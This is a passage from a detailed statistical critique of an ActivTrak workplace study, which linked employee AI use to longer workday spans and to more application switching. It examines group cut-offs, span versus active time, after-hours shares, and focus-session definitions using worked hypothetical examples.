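| 580 minutes, longer than anyone else's | 484 minutes | 36 minutes | 70 minutes |

In the second row, the error exaggerates the gap by almost half. With these group sizes, the measured gap is too large whenever hidden users' days average less than about 487 minutes, which is still longer than a true non-user's day. Work on unmonitored devices can have a similar effect because it may shorten a hidden user's recorded day, however long they actually worked.

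In the worst case from the Hubstaff poll, 63% of recorded non-users would be hidden users. If they worked the same hours as visible users, a measured gap of 90 minutes would imply, by the same formula, a true gap of about four hours, which is hard to believe for office staff. Either hidden use is much rarer than that, or hidden users have workdays closer to those of non-users. The second seems likely for people who ask AI one or two questions a day on their phones.

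## How workers were grouped by amount of AI use

Once the Productivity Lab had each worker's AI minutes and sessions, it could sort the workers by how much they used AI. Tech Times UK reported these cut-offs for the three groups of users:

| Group | AI use per day | Sessions per day |
|---|---|---|
| Non-users | none recorded | none |
| Light users | under 10 minutes | no requirement reported |
| Regular users | 10 to 45 minutes | no requirement reported |
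| Heavy users | more than 45 minutes | at least five |

Gil reported the same definition of heavy users, so the session requirement is unlikely to be one journalist's mistake. Neither account defines non-users, but the plain meaning is workers with no recorded AI use. ActivTrak uses that meaning in AI Insights, where someone who worked 22 days without opening an AI tool is at "Stage 0".

If the study applied this rule to its whole period of almost six months, one visit to a chatbot in April was enough to make someone a light user. The more days a worker has on record, the more likely such a visit becomes. Suppose a worker has a 1% chance of opening an AI tool on any given workday. Over 120 workdays, the chance of never opening one is 0.99¹²⁰, or about 30%. With the same habits, the chance is about 74% for someone who joined in mid-August and has only 30 days on record, and just under 50%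 for someone who works three days a week. Unless the Lab required a minimum number of days, new hires and part-timers would be over-represented among the non-users, and part-timers often have shorter days.

### Long sessions and the gap in the definitions

Under the definitions as reported, a worker who uses AI for 60 minutes a day in three long sessions doesn't fit any group, because they are over the limit for regular use but have too few sessions for heavy use.

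Some workers may have used AI for hours a day but in too few sessions to qualify as heavy users. The Lab may have counted them as regular users, or it may have excluded them, in which case the study doesn't cover people who work with AI in long stretches. A programmer could fall into this group by spending four hours in an AI code editor in two unbroken blocks, if the Lab counted all time in the editor as AI use. The session requirement also means that heavy users go in and out of AI tools several times a day, which matters for interpreting the study's results on application switching.

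The stages in AI Insights, unlike the study's groups, cover every combination of minutes and sessions. Someone who used AI for an hour each workday, spread over three sessions, would be at Stage 2, the second highest. The top stage requires more than five sessions a day, while the study's heavy group requires at least five.

### Which days the average includes

The Lab probably based "more than 45 minutes a day" on some kind of average. Read literally, the phrase would exclude a worker who used AI for 45 minutes or less on even one day in six months. The choice of average can move a worker from one end of the scale to the other.

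Omar, a hypothetical accountant, uses a chatbot only every fourth week, when he writes reports. He uses AI on 30 of his 120 workdays, for a total of 100 minutes over eight sessions on each of those days.

| Basis for grading Omar | AI minutes per day | Sessions per day | Group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average of all 120 workdays | 25 | 2 | Regular |
| Typical day (the median, or middle value) | 0 | 0 | Non-user, or light |
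| Average of the 30 days with AI use | 100 | 8 | Heavy |

The AI Insights product averages over all active days, so the study probably did too. That would make Omar a regular user.

The Lab may not always have averaged in this way. In its 2025 report, ActivTrak put AI use at nearly 10 minutes a day, but a year later it reported that AI tools took up 0.8% of total hours in 2025. With roughly seven hours of daily screen time, that is a little over three minutes a day, or about four counting only the 80% of employees who used AI. The share had risen eightfold since 2023, so the later figure should have been higher. If ActivTrak averaged only over days with AI use in the earlier report, that would explain the difference, although a change in the sample or the list of tools might too.

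A six-month average also hides changes during those months. Someone who started using a chatbot in early August, for 90 minutes every workday, would have about 40 days of use out of 120. Their average would be 30 minutes a day, which makes them a regular user, so the four months before they started using AI would count towards the workday of AI users.

Such changes are common in ActivTrak's data. In *The ActivTrak AI Adoption Maturity Model*, Aldrete described a financial company where the share of staff who didn't use AI fell from 43% to 29% in six months. Heavy use seems to be even less stable. According to ActivTrak, about 70% of workers at Stage 3, the highest stage it measures, stayed there from one quarter to the next. The stage grew from 1,739 workers in the first quarter of 2026 to 2,369 in the second. If the 70% held for that quarter, about 1,200 of the 2,369 had been there in the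 first quarter, and nearly half were new. The October study's heavy group has a different definition, but if it changed as fast, many of its members were heavy users for only part of the period.

### Longer days contain more AI minutes

The cut-offs are in minutes of AI use per day, so a worker's group depends partly on how long their workday is. Two people who both use AI for 5.2 minutes of every hour they work can fall into different groups. One who works 7.6 hours a day uses AI for about 40 minutes and counts as a regular user, while one who works 9.1 hours uses it for about 47 minutes and counts as a heavy user. At this rate, the cut-off between the two groups falls at a workday of about 8 hours 39 minutes.

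The session requirement is also easier to meet in a longer workday. Someone who starts 0.6 AI sessions an hour averages 4.6 in a 7.6-hour day, which is too few, and 5.5 in a 9.1-hour day, which is enough.

This matters because the study then compares the groups' workdays. Part of what it finds could be built into the way it forms the groups. To get a sense of how large that part might be, imagine 2,000 workers, half with 7.6-hour days and half with 9.1-hour days. AI has no effect on anyone's hours, and both halves have the same mix of habits. (For simplicity, the example leaves out sessions.)

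| AI minutes per hour worked | Share of each half | Group with a 7.6-hour day | Group with a 9.1-hour day |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 40% | Non-user | Non-user |
| 1 | 30% | Light (8 minutes) | Light (9 minutes) |
| 3 | 20% | Regular (23 minutes) | Regular (27 minutes) |
| 5.2 | 5% | Regular (40 minutes) | Heavy (47 minutes) |
| 8 | 5% | Heavy (61 minutes) | Heavy (73 minutes) |

The non-users' average day is 8.35 hours. The heavy group has 50 workers with short days and 100 with long ones, so its average is 8.6 hours. Heavy users appear to work 15 minutes a day longer than non-users, even though AI use and hours worked are unrelated. If 10% rather than 5% of each half used AI for 5.2 minutes an hour, and correspondingly fewer used it for 3 minutes, the difference would be 22.5 minutes.

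The size of the effect depends on how many people are near the cut-off and how much their hours vary. In plausible cases it is well under 90 minutes, so it could explain some of the published gap but hardly all of it. It also makes little difference to a comparison of all AI users with non-users, because someone who moves from regular to heavy use is still an AI user.

### Grading by share of work time

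The Lab could have removed this link by grouping workers by the share of their work time spent in AI tools. The two people who use AI for 5.2 minutes an hour both have a share of 8.7%, however long they work. AI Insights already calculates such a share by dividing AI time by productive time. In ActivTrak's example, 42 minutes of AI use in seven productive hours is 10%.

Grouping workers by the share of their productive time spent on AI also introduces a bias when AI use does not grow with the length of the day. If two people each spend 45 minutes a day on the same AI-assisted report, that is 10.7% of the day for someone with seven productive hours and 9.4% for someone with eight. A 10% cut-off would put only the person with the shorter day in the upper group. Grouping by share can therefore make heavy users' days look shorter, while grouping by minutes can make them look longer.

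Errors in recorded productive time also make the AI share inaccurate. If the person with 42 minutes of AI use spends two of their seven hours on the phone instead of at the computer, the software may record only five productive hours, and the share rises from 10% to 14% with no change in AI use.

Neither method is neutral unless one knows how AI use varies with hours. The best check would be to publish the results under both methods. If heavy users had longer days either way, the choice of method could not explain the difference. According to ActivTrak, its AI Insights dashboard lists each person's share, minutes and sessions, so the company can calculate all three from its logs. For the October study, it has published only groups based on minutes and sessions.

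### The "sweet spot" of March 2026

ActivTrak's earlier State of the Workplace report measured AI use as a share of total work hours. It found the highest productivity, 95%, among employees who spent 7–10% of their hours in AI tools. ActivTrak called this range the "sweet spot" and reported that only 3% of AI users were in it.

Heavy use begins at 45 minutes a day, which is about 9% of an 8.4-hour day, the shorter of the two averages published for AI users in October. That is within the range ActivTrak recommended seven months earlier, which would be about 35 to 50 minutes in a day of that length. However, the March report defines "total time" as time at a screen, which is shorter than the span of the day. It gives 6 hours 36 minutes of productive time and an efficiency of 95%, which implies just under seven hours of screen time. The recommended range is then about 29 to 42 minutes, and heavy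 use begins slightly above it. Either way, many of the people whom ActivTrak considered most productive in March would be near the border between regular and heavy use in October. The 57% of AI users who spent less than 1% of their hours in AI tools would all be light users.

The evidence for a sweet spot in AI use was already weak. "Productivity" here most likely means the report's "productive efficiency", which is the percentage of screen time spent in productive programs and doesn't measure output. The report also gives 95% for the whole workforce. If both figures use the same measure, the best group was less than one percentage point above the average employee.

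### The maturity stages of July 2026

By July the Lab had replaced these bands with stages of "AI adoption maturity". *Moving Beyond the Hype* (Altemus, 2026) defined the stages by how regularly people used AI, whether it took up more than 10% of their time, and how often they used it in a day. The fuller criteria below come from the AI Insights documentation and closely match the July summary, so the Lab probably used them.

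| Stage | Share of workers in July | Criteria in AI Insights |
|---|---|---|
| 0, no usage | about 57% | No recorded AI use |
| 1, research assistance | 27% | AI on fewer than half of workdays, or on at least half but not all of them for up to 10% of productive time |
| 2, task execution | 14% | AI every workday, or on at least half of workdays for more than 10% of productive time, without meeting the criteria for Stage 3 |
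| 3, workflow integration | 2% | More than five sessions a day, with AI either every workday for more than 10% of productive time or on at least half of workdays for more than 20% |

These stages don't match October's groups. Someone who asks a chatbot one quick question every workday is at Stage 2 but would be a light user in October's groups. Omar, who uses AI for 100 minutes at a time but only every fourth week, is at Stage 1. He could be a heavy user in October's groups if the Lab averaged only over days with AI use.

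The names of the stages also suggest more than the criteria measure. The criteria are how often and for how long employees use AI, but Aldrete, ActivTrak's chief product officer, wrote that maturity measures "how work changes, not how often employees use AI". A worker who opened a chatbot six times a day for reasons unrelated to work could reach "workflow integration" if they used it for long enough.

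Altemus reported shorter workday spans for the deepest users of AI. Spans averaged 6 hours 46 minutes at Stage 3, compared with 7 hours 5 minutes at Stage 2. The difference is only 19 minutes, and some of it may arise because the stages depend partly on AI's share of productive time, a measure that tends to pick out people with short days. The October study grouped workers by minutes of AI use, which favours the opposite result. The change from shares to minutes could help explain why the Lab associated intensive AI use with shorter days in July and AI use with longer days in October, although the two analyses also compared different groups.

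The spans are hard to reconcile, since even the 7 hours 5 minutes at Stage 2 is about half an hour less than October's figure for non-users. ActivTrak warned readers in July not to compare the report's figures with data it published earlier or at the same time, because it may define its measures differently.

### The case for moderate use

In the August commentary for Fortune, Farris used the July stages to argue that most employees do best with a moderate level of AI adoption. Farris based this on "healthy utilization", which peaked at 75% at Stage 2 and was about 5 points lower at Stage 3. Employees count as healthy when their daily productive hours are close enough to a goal, and ActivTrak's July release gave the range as 4 to 9 hours.

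The measure is therefore based on hours in productive programs, as it was in March. An employee who used AI to cut the same work from eight hours to three and a half would move out of the healthy range. A lower figure at Stage 3 could mean that some people there work too much, some work too little, or AI agents do part of their work while their screens are idle.

Farris's argument also does not translate into a number of minutes. Stage 2 includes people who use AI for two minutes every workday and people who use it for two hours in three sessions. Both could follow the advice to use AI moderately, but in the October study the first would be light users and the second would not fall into any group.

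## How the length of the workday was measured

After grouping the workers, the Productivity Lab compared the length of their workdays, measured as "workday span." Press accounts don't define "span," but the study probably used the definition in ActivTrak's AI Insights documentation, which is the average time between a user's first and last recorded activity in a working day. This is likely because AI Insights makes much the same comparison as the study, subtracting the span of staff who don't use AI from the span of staff at each stage of AI adoption.

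### Span and active time

A span includes lunch or a trip to the dentist, while active time stops soon after the typing and clicking do. Ines and Paul, two invented workers, both spend seven hours a day at the keyboard:

| | Ines | Paul |
|---|---|---|
| At the keyboard | 8:30–12:00 and 12:30–16:00 | 8:30–12:00, 13:00–15:00 and 16:00–17:30 |
| Active time | 7 hours | 7 hours |
| Workday span | 7.5 hours | 9 hours |

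Paul does no more work than Ines, but his span is 90 minutes longer because he takes longer breaks. That difference is as large as the gap in the study's headline. A span can also be longer because someone works more, and the published averages don't separate the two causes.

ActivTrak could distinguish a longer span from more work because its product measures "Active Hrs/Day", which ActivTrak defines as screen time without passive time. If heavy AI users had both longer spans and more active hours than non-users, the case that they work more would be much stronger. The press accounts contain no figures on active hours for any group.

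### Late emails and short Saturdays

Suppose Ines stops work at 16:00 as usual, then answers one email at 21:00. Her span for that day is 12.5 hours, five hours longer than normal, although she did only a few extra minutes of work. If she does this on three workdays in ten, her average span rises by 90 minutes. If she does it on one workday in six, the average rises by 50 minutes.

ActivTrak's definition sets no minimum length for the first or last activity, so a brief look at the inbox can lengthen the measured workday as much as an evening of work. The definition and the published figures use averages, which are more sensitive to occasional late activity than medians. With late emails on three days in ten, Ines's median span would still be 7.5 hours.

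Very short days have the opposite effect. ActivTrak's *Working Hours* describes a report that shows each user's first and last activity for each day, so a Saturday with half an hour of email would have an entry too. If the Lab counted every day with recorded activity as a working day, someone with five spans of 8.5 hours and one of half an hour would average about 7 hours 10 minutes, 80 minutes less than without the Saturday. The Lab may have excluded weekends or very short days, but no such rule appears in the accounts.

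### What "up to 90 minutes" means

Non-users averaged 7.6 hours a day and AI users averaged 8.4 to 9.1, a gap of 48 to 90 minutes. ActivTrak published the averages to one decimal place, so each end of that gap could be off by up to six minutes. Over a five-day week, the gap adds up to 4 to 7.5 hours.

"Up to" refers to the group of AI users with the longest average day. Individuals can differ by more, since two colleagues can easily have spans that are three hours apart. The typical difference between AI users and non-users would fall between the smallest and largest group differences, depending on the groups' unpublished sizes.

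The non-users' days look unusual compared with the Lab's earlier figures. In March 2025, ActivTrak reported that the average workday began at around 8:00 and ended at 16:39, which is about 8 hours 39 minutes. The average it published a year later was 8 hours 44 minutes. The AI users' range of 8.4 to 9.1 hours includes both averages. The non-users' 7.6 hours is about an hour shorter than either, and shorter than a nine-to-five day, even though a span includes breaks.

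The samples differ, and the spans in the July analysis were even shorter. Still, the headline could equally have been that people who don't use AI have unusually short recorded days. Readers would then probably have asked about part-time work before asking how AI affects people.

### After-hours work

Tech Times UK reported that heavy users spent 32.3% of their workday outside scheduled hours, compared with 31.9% for non-users. Heavy users also recorded 18 more minutes of after-hours work a day. Tech Times UK concluded that heavy users' longer days accounted for much of this difference.

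If the percentages are shares of the span, non-users did 0.319 × 456 = 145 minutes of after-hours work a day, and heavy users did 163. If the heavy users' share had also been 31.9%, they would still have recorded about 16 of the 18 extra minutes because their days were longer. So the figures give little sign that heavy users do an unusually large share of their work in the evening.

### Which group had the longest days

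None of the accounts that distinguish the groups gives a separate average span for each, so it is unclear whether the heaviest users of AI had the 9.1-hour days. The after-hours figures can be used to test whether they did. The table shows how much extra after-hours work heavy users would have at different average spans, again taking the percentages as shares of the span.

| Heavy users' average span | After-hours work at 32.3% | Extra compared with non-users |
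|---|---|---|
| 8.4 hours | 163 minutes | 17 minutes |
| 8.75 hours | 170 minutes | 24 minutes |
| 9.1 hours | 176 minutes | 31 minutes |

The published difference of 18 minutes corresponds to a span of about 8 hours 26 minutes. Allowing for rounding in the published figures, the heavy users' average would be between about 8.3 and 8.5 hours. That is the bottom of the range for AI users, and their gap to non-users would be about 50 minutes.

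If this is right, the 90 minutes belongs to some other group, perhaps the light or the regular users. AI users would then have longer days than non-users, but the people who used AI most would have shorter days than some who used it less. This is more surprising because the Lab formed the groups with a cut-off in minutes, which tends to put people with long days among the heavy users. The pattern would bring the October result closer to July's, in which the workers with the deepest AI use had shorter spans than those one stage below.

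The size of the gap between AI users and non-users, and what it suggests, would depend on which group of AI users had the longest workdays. Suppose that 70 of every 100 AI users are light users, 25 are regular and 5 are heavy, and that one group averages 9.1 hours and the other two 8.4. The average gap between all AI users and non-users is 77 minutes if the light users have the longest days, and 59 minutes if the regular users do. In the first case, the people with the longest days would use AI for less than ten minutes a day, which would make it harder to believe that AI use itself fills the extra time.

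A serious objection to this inference is that the percentages may be shares of productive time rather than of the span. ActivTrak's guide to time measurement explains that its product divides productive time into scheduled and non-scheduled hours. Tech Times UK's phrase, a proportion of the "workday", could describe either measure. If the Lab used productive time, and non-users had six productive hours a day, the figures imply that heavy users had about 6 hours 51 minutes.

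The difference is again about 50 minutes, and assuming five or seven hours for non-users hardly changes it. But this would be 50 more minutes in productive programs, which is better evidence of extra work than a longer span. The heavy users' span would still be unknown. They could have 9.1-hour days, with the other 40 minutes of the gap spent on breaks, personal browsing or programs their employers had not classified.

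There are also two smaller doubts. First, the Lab may have averaged each worker's own percentage, which would make multiplying it by the group's average span only an approximation. If people with long days also do more of their work after hours, the method understates the minutes for both groups. This pattern would have to be much stronger among non-users to account for the 13-minute discrepancy for a 9.1-hour day. Second, the range from 8.4 to 9.1 hours may not be a comparison of light, regular and heavy users. The Lab also compared types of AI tool, so the longest days could belong to the users of one type.

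Heavy users probably weren't the group with the 9.1-hour average, but the evidence is thin. ActivTrak could settle the question by publishing three averages.

### Scheduled hours

Nearly a third of the recorded day fell outside scheduled hours for both heavy users and non-users. That is a surprisingly large share for office staff, given that non-users' average span was under eight hours. If the share is of the span, non-users spent 2 hours 25 minutes of the day outside their schedule and only 5 hours 11 minutes inside it. On an eight-hour schedule, they would have missed almost three scheduled hours a day. For example, someone on a nine-to-five schedule would have these figures if they worked from 6:35 to 14:11.

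The most likely explanation is that the schedules in the software often differ from the hours people have agreed to work. ActivTrak defines non-scheduled work as productive activity outside the schedule in the customer's account settings. In one of its examples, Marcus finishes a presentation at 20:00, reviews documents at 6:00 and does planning on a Saturday. All of this counts as non-scheduled work because his company's default schedule is 9:00 to 17:00, Monday to Friday. Another example uses a schedule of 8:00 to 17:00.

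Employers can set scheduled start and end times in the software, which then reports how often staff start late or stop early. A company that doesn't use those reports has little reason to keep its schedules accurate. It is unknown whether the Lab used each company's settings or applied one schedule to everyone.

An ordinary early start can account for much of the after-hours work. Altemus reported in *Benchmark Your Workforce* that most employees now log in by 7:48. On a nine-to-five schedule, someone who starts at 7:48 does 72 minutes of after-hours work before nine, about half of the non-users' 145 minutes. Those minutes count as after-hours work even if the person goes home at 15:30, when they would not ordinarily be called that.

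Differences between colleagues' schedules can further increase the share of time that falls outside nine-to-five. Suppose that half of a company's staff work from 6:00 to 14:39 and the other half from 10:00 to 18:39. Their average start and end times are 8:00 and 16:39, the same as in ActivTrak's 2025 report. Everyone's span is 8 hours 39 minutes, but 27% of the staff's combined time falls outside a nine-to-five schedule.

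Time zones may also affect how much work counts as after hours. In March 2026 ActivTrak began to offer one of its reports in each user's own time zone, at first only to selected accounts, which suggests that the report had previously used a single time zone for the whole account. An employee in California who works from 9:00 to 17:00 is working from 12:00 to 20:00 New York time, so a 9:00 to 17:00 schedule set to New York time would count three of those eight hours as after hours. The agent records the computer's time zone, and the Lab may have used it to correct for this.

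Weekend work counts in full, whatever the weekday schedule. In the same article, Altemus said that some employees work on weekends, many of them now for 8 to 9 hours per weekend. If the Lab included Saturdays and Sundays, a modest number of these employees could noticeably raise the average share.

Some of the 18 extra minutes may therefore be early mornings, weekends, or normal hours that someone never entered in the settings, rather than evening work. The comparison between the groups is more reliable than the percentages, because a wrong schedule affects AI users and non-users at the same company alike. But the comparison is also affected if AI users are more common at companies with flexible hours or in distant offices.

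### How the coverage changed the claim

In the study's title, ActivTrak wrote that AI users "have workdays" up to 90 minutes longer, which is accurate for the span of the workday. Most of the coverage said instead that AI users work longer. Gil used the word "spanned" for the averages, but also wrote that AI users "work up to 90 minutes longer each day". The headline of Moore's article described them as "working up to 90 minutes extra every day", and The Village Україна reported that AI users work 8.4 to 9.1 hours a day on average.

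As Ines and Paul show, a workday that is 90 minutes longer doesn't necessarily contain 90 minutes of extra work. The Lab's figures for 2025 allow a rough estimate of the difference. The average workday that year lasted 8 hours 44 minutes, of which 6 hours 36 minutes, or 76%, was productive time. If that proportion held for everyone in the October study, the gap of 48 to 90 minutes would contain about 36 to 68 minutes of extra productive time. It may not have held, so the true amount could be higher or lower.

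Wilkins went further than the others by calling the spans "active" workdays, which is wrong in ActivTrak's own terms, and by assigning the whole range to heavy users. The second claim implies that the study linked intensive AI use to the longest days, which the after-hours figures make doubtful. Wilkins also wrote that heavy users spend "extra billable time" after hours, but the software doesn't record whether anyone bills or pays for the time, and many office workers receive a fixed salary.

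Two outlets were more careful, though not in their headlines. Tech Times UK distinguished spans from active work, but its headline also used "working". PCWPlus' *Egy tanulmány szerint több időt tölt munkával, aki rendszeresen AI-t használ*, a Hungarian report from 3 November, noted that the difference reached an hour and a half only in the most extreme case, but its headline says that regular AI users spend more time working.

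The journalists' mistake is partly understandable, because ActivTrak has mixed up the two kinds of measure in its own advice. Altemus's article tells customers to compare the average workday of 8 hours 44 minutes with the "Screen Time Hrs/Day" of their own staff. That average is almost certainly a span. Screen time was just under seven hours in the Lab's other figures, and a day that starts at 7:48 and lasts 8 hours 44 minutes ends at 16:32, close to the finishing time in the 2025 report. A manager whose staff averaged a normal seven hours of screen time would wrongly conclude from the article that they worked much shorter days than other people and might be "at risk of underutilization".

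## How application switching and focus were measured

The study also looked at how workers spent their day: how often they moved from one program or website to another (an application switch), and how long they worked without interruption (a focus session). The press accounts don't include ActivTrak's exact rule for counting either. The published averages also compare different groups from one measure to the next:

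| Measure | AI group | Compared with |
|---|---|---|
| Application switches per hour | Heavy users: 1.1 | Non-users: 0.95 |
| Average focus session | Heavy users: 37.8 minutes | Light users: 48.2 minutes |
| Share of time in meetings | All AI users: 3% | Non-users: 5% |
| Application switches per hour, by type of tool | Embedded AI: 0.6 | Browser-based AI: 1.7 to 4.2 |

### One extra switch in seven hours

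According to Tech Times UK, heavy users switched 15.2% more often than non-users. Both rates are low, so the difference is only 0.14 switches an hour, or about one extra switch every seven hours.

ActivTrak's switching figures are far too low to include every move between programs. Murty, Dadlani and Das (2022), in *How Much Time and Energy Do We Waste Toggling Between Applications?*, tracked 137 people in 20 teams at three large American companies for up to five weeks. The average person switched nearly 1,200 times a day, or about 150 times an hour over an eight-hour day, which is roughly 140 times the rate of ActivTrak's heavy users. Two of the three authors work for Soroco, which makes software that tracks how teams use applications, so they too have a commercial interest in the subject. But Vaid and Whillans also found thousands of switches a day.

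Even on a quiet morning, Nina, the hypothetical analyst, switched applications four times in 90 minutes, from Word to Outlook, then to Zoom, a chatbot and back to Word. That is about 2.7 switches an hour, more than twice the heavy users' average.

### What ActivTrak may have counted

The Productivity Lab must have counted something less frequent than changes of window. It may have counted "attention shifts", which ActivTrak's *Insights Data Glossary* describes as bursts of switching that exceed a set limit within one minute. By default, going from email to PowerPoint to Slack in a minute counts as an attention shift. So does the first move from a productive program to an unproductive one.

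But attention shifts also seem to be too common. Each shift adds at most the next three minutes to a worker's "multitasking time". ActivTrak's State of the Workplace report (2026) put average multitasking time at 93 minutes a day, which would take at least 31 shifts, or more than four an hour over seven hours of screen time.

A coarser rule could produce rates near one an hour. RescueTime's *What are shifts?* describes a time tracker that divides the day into five-minute blocks, labels each block with the kind of activity that took up the most time, and counts a shift only when the label changes. Someone who switched between a report and a chatbot 20 times in five minutes might have no shifts. It is unknown whether the Lab used such a rule.

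It is also unclear which hours the rates refer to. If the Lab divided switches by the workday span, long breaks would lower the rate. If Ines and Paul, the invented pair with equal active time, each switched eight times a day, their rates would be 1.07 and 0.89 switches an hour, because Paul's span is 90 minutes longer. That difference is larger than the one between heavy users and non-users. AI users have longer spans, so dividing by span would make their switching look less frequent than it is.

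The definition of heavy use makes the low rate even harder to explain. Heavy users have at least five AI sessions a day. A session with a browser chatbot usually takes two switches, one to the chatbot and one back, so five sessions mean about ten switches. At 1.1 switches an hour, a heavy user would make fewer than eight of any kind in seven hours. Either the Lab's count omits many visits to AI tools, or many heavy users have AI inside their main program and don't need to switch.

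### Focus sessions of heavy and light users

Heavy users' focus sessions were 10.4 minutes (22%) shorter than light users'. The accounts contain no focus figure for non-users, who were the earlier comparison group.

Without the average for non-users, readers can't tell whether AI users have shorter focus sessions than non-users. If non-users averaged 55 minutes, sessions would get shorter as AI use increased. If they averaged 40, light users would have longer sessions than non-users, and heavy users' sessions would be only about two minutes shorter than non-users'. Mauch's statement that AI contributes to "shorter focus sessions" fits the first case much better.

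Employees can also have shorter sessions without doing less focused work in total. Five sessions of 48.2 minutes add up to about four hours, as do between six and seven sessions of 37.8 minutes. In March 2025, ActivTrak reported that AI users had 27 minutes less total focus time a day than other employees. The accounts of the October study don't include total focus time.

### The 13-minute discrepancy

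ActivTrak's State of the Workplace report put the average focused session at 13 minutes 7 seconds in 2025, down from 14 minutes 23 seconds in 2023. The October averages are about three to four times as long.

A different mix of workers is unlikely to explain this. In the March report, the share of screen time that people spent focused ranged only from 56% for remote-first workers to 64% for those always in the office. A difference in definition is more likely, and ActivTrak's documents contain several to choose from:

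| ActivTrak's measure | What ends or excludes a stretch of work | Average in 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Focused session | Attention shifts, interruptions, and time in chat or meeting software | 13 minutes 7 seconds |
| Productive session | Unproductive or unclassified activity | 27 minutes 30 seconds |
| Focused time in AI Insights | Switching applications; stretches below a set length, for example 30 minutes, don't count | None published |

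The minimum length in the last row could explain the discrepancy. ActivTrak writes in its AI Insights glossary that focused time "typically" consists of sessions longer than a configurable threshold. If the Lab excluded sessions under 30 minutes, the average would have to be above 30, as both October figures are.

A rough calculation is consistent with this. If focus sessions average 13 minutes and an interruption is equally likely at every moment, a session that has already lasted 30 minutes will go on for another 13 on average. Sessions that pass the 30-minute threshold would therefore average about 43 minutes, which is midway between the figures for heavy and light users. Only about one session in ten would be long enough to count.

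If this is what the Lab did, the 22% understates the difference between the groups, because heavy users' sessions would run an average of 7.8 minutes past the threshold and light users' 18.2 minutes. But the result would describe only the longest one in ten sessions.

The Lab may instead have used productive sessions, which are longer because chats and meetings don't interrupt them. Office-only workers' productive sessions averaged 41 minutes in the March report. If the Lab used this measure, the way employers classify AI tools would affect the result. Opening a chatbot that the employer has left unclassified ends a productive session, even when the worker is asking it about a report they are writing. Heavy users open AI tools at least five times a day, so their sessions could be shorter for this reason alone.

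Other companies' figures depend just as much on how they define focus or interruptions. Rize's time tracker, as described in *Calculating Focus Time*, automatically creates a focus session only when someone spends about 75% of a period of at least 15 minutes in programs marked as focus work, so brief departures don't end the session. Microsoft counts meetings, emails and notifications as interruptions and found that people using its office software are interrupted every two minutes on average, so hardly anyone would have a 38-minute focus session by that standard.

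### Time in meetings

AI users spent 3% of their time in meetings, compared with 5% for non-users. If these are shares of the workday span, AI users had about 15 or 16 minutes of meetings a day and non-users about 23. Because the percentages are rounded to whole numbers, the gap could be from one to three percentage points.

These figures are low for office staff, perhaps because the software misses much of a call when people listen without touching the keyboard or mouse. It also credits time to the window in front, so someone who asks a chatbot questions during a call has less recorded meeting time than a colleague on the same call who keeps its window in front. AI users could therefore attend as many meetings as non-users and still have a smaller share of their time recorded as meetings.

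The result contrasts with ActivTrak's March 2025 finding that AI users spent 17 minutes more a day on collaboration than other employees. Both findings can be right, because ActivTrak counts chat and messaging as collaboration, and AI users may write more messages and hold fewer meetings.

In ActivTrak's usual definition, meetings interrupt focus, so fewer meetings should give AI users longer focus sessions, other things being equal. The published figures don't include the focus average for non-users, so we can't tell whether this happens.

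### Embedded and browser-based AI

Switching rates differed much more between types of tool than between heavy users and non-users. Workers whose AI was embedded in their main program switched 0.6 times an hour, while users of browser-based AI switched 1.7 to 4.2 times. ActivTrak calls the extra effort of moving between separate programs a "swivel-chair tax". Murty and colleagues had earlier written of a "toggling tax" and of "swivel chair" roles, in which people carry data between systems that don't connect.

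Users of embedded AI switched applications 0.6 times an hour, about 37% less often than people who used no AI. Mauch's general statement that AI contributes to "more application switching" therefore doesn't apply to them.

The figures also hint at who the heavy users are. If every heavy user belongs to one of the two tool groups and switches at that group's average rate, between 55% and 86% of them would have to use embedded AI to produce the overall average of 1.1, depending on where browser users fall in the range from 1.7 to 4.2. Unless the Lab counted all time in code editors such as Cursor as AI use, that would be surprising, because employees spend far more time in ChatGPT than in Cursor.

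Opening a chatbot may itself count as a switch, which would raise the measured rate for chatbot users relative to users of embedded AI. Suppose two workers each make 0.6 other switches an hour and consult AI eight times in a seven-hour day. The worker with embedded AI would stay at 0.6, while the one who goes to a browser tab and back each time would add 16 switches, bringing the rate to 2.9. The rate would be about 1.7 with four visits a day and about 4.3 with 13, so ordinary chatbot use could produce the whole published range.

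Those moves do happen, and they are what ActivTrak means by the tax. But they don't show that browser-based AI makes the rest of a person's work more scattered. Counting them also misses the attention that embedded AI takes up, because turning from a document to an AI panel beside it isn't counted as a switch.

Some evidence suggests that embedded tools are less distracting. For *Sidekick* (2026), researchers asked people how they combine AI tools with other work. One participant could use suggestions that appeared within the text "immediately without shifting", while others kept switching back to a separate tool to check its progress. These are a few people's impressions, and they give little indication of how large the difference is.

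Occupation also makes it hard to attribute switching rates to the type of AI used. Software engineers, who mostly use embedded AI, also averaged 0.6 switches an hour. A code editor typically holds a programmer's files, search and command line in one program, so an engineer can change tasks many times without leaving it. In ActivTrak's example of multitasking, a project manager moves rapidly between email, project software and chat. That person would switch often with or without a chatbot, and giving them embedded AI wouldn't bring their rate down to an engineer's.

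Comparing people in the same job would help. *Evolving with AI* (2026) did this for software developers, using logs of how often they activated their code editor's window. Activations rose by 6.4 a month among developers who used AI in the editor and fell by 7.6 a month among non-users. When asked, about as many developers said AI had increased their switching as said it had reduced it. The study didn't compare embedded AI with chatbots in a browser, so it doesn't refute ActivTrak's result, but it suggests that the low switching rate among users of embedded AI is due more to the editor than to the AI.

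### Switching, focus and the quality of work

ActivTrak's *The Hidden Costs of Context Switching*, an article that ends by promoting the company's software, argues that switching between tasks lowers productivity and the quality of work. The article also cites a University of California study in which people who were often interrupted worked faster to make up the time.

Even if the general claim is right, one extra switch a day may not matter much. Murty and colleagues estimated that people need a little over two seconds to reorient after a switch. ActivTrak's software counts a longer period, up to three minutes after an attention shift, as multitasking, but even three minutes is a small part of a workday.

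It is just as hard to draw a judgement from the focus figures. ActivTrak writes on the help page for its *Focus & Collaboration* dashboard that high-quality work needs at least 20 minutes of uninterrupted focus. Heavy users' average session in the October figures is well above that minimum, while the average employee's session in the March figures is below it.

Switching applications can also improve the work. Someone who leaves a chatbot to check its figures against the original accounts adds to their switch count, while someone who pastes the answer into a report and spends 40 minutes formatting it has a long focus session. Murty and colleagues want companies to reduce switching but accept that not all of it is bad.

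Six-month averages also don't show whether people switched more before or after using AI. Vaid and Whillans found that employees used generative AI on days when their work was already more fragmented than usual, but that after using it they moved between fewer programs and stayed in each for longer. Day-to-day differences within the same person accounted for 44.6% of the variation in fragmentation, more than lasting differences between people did. Heavy users might therefore switch more because they turn to AI on hectic days. ActivTrak could test this by comparing switching in the hour before each AI session with switching in the hour after it.

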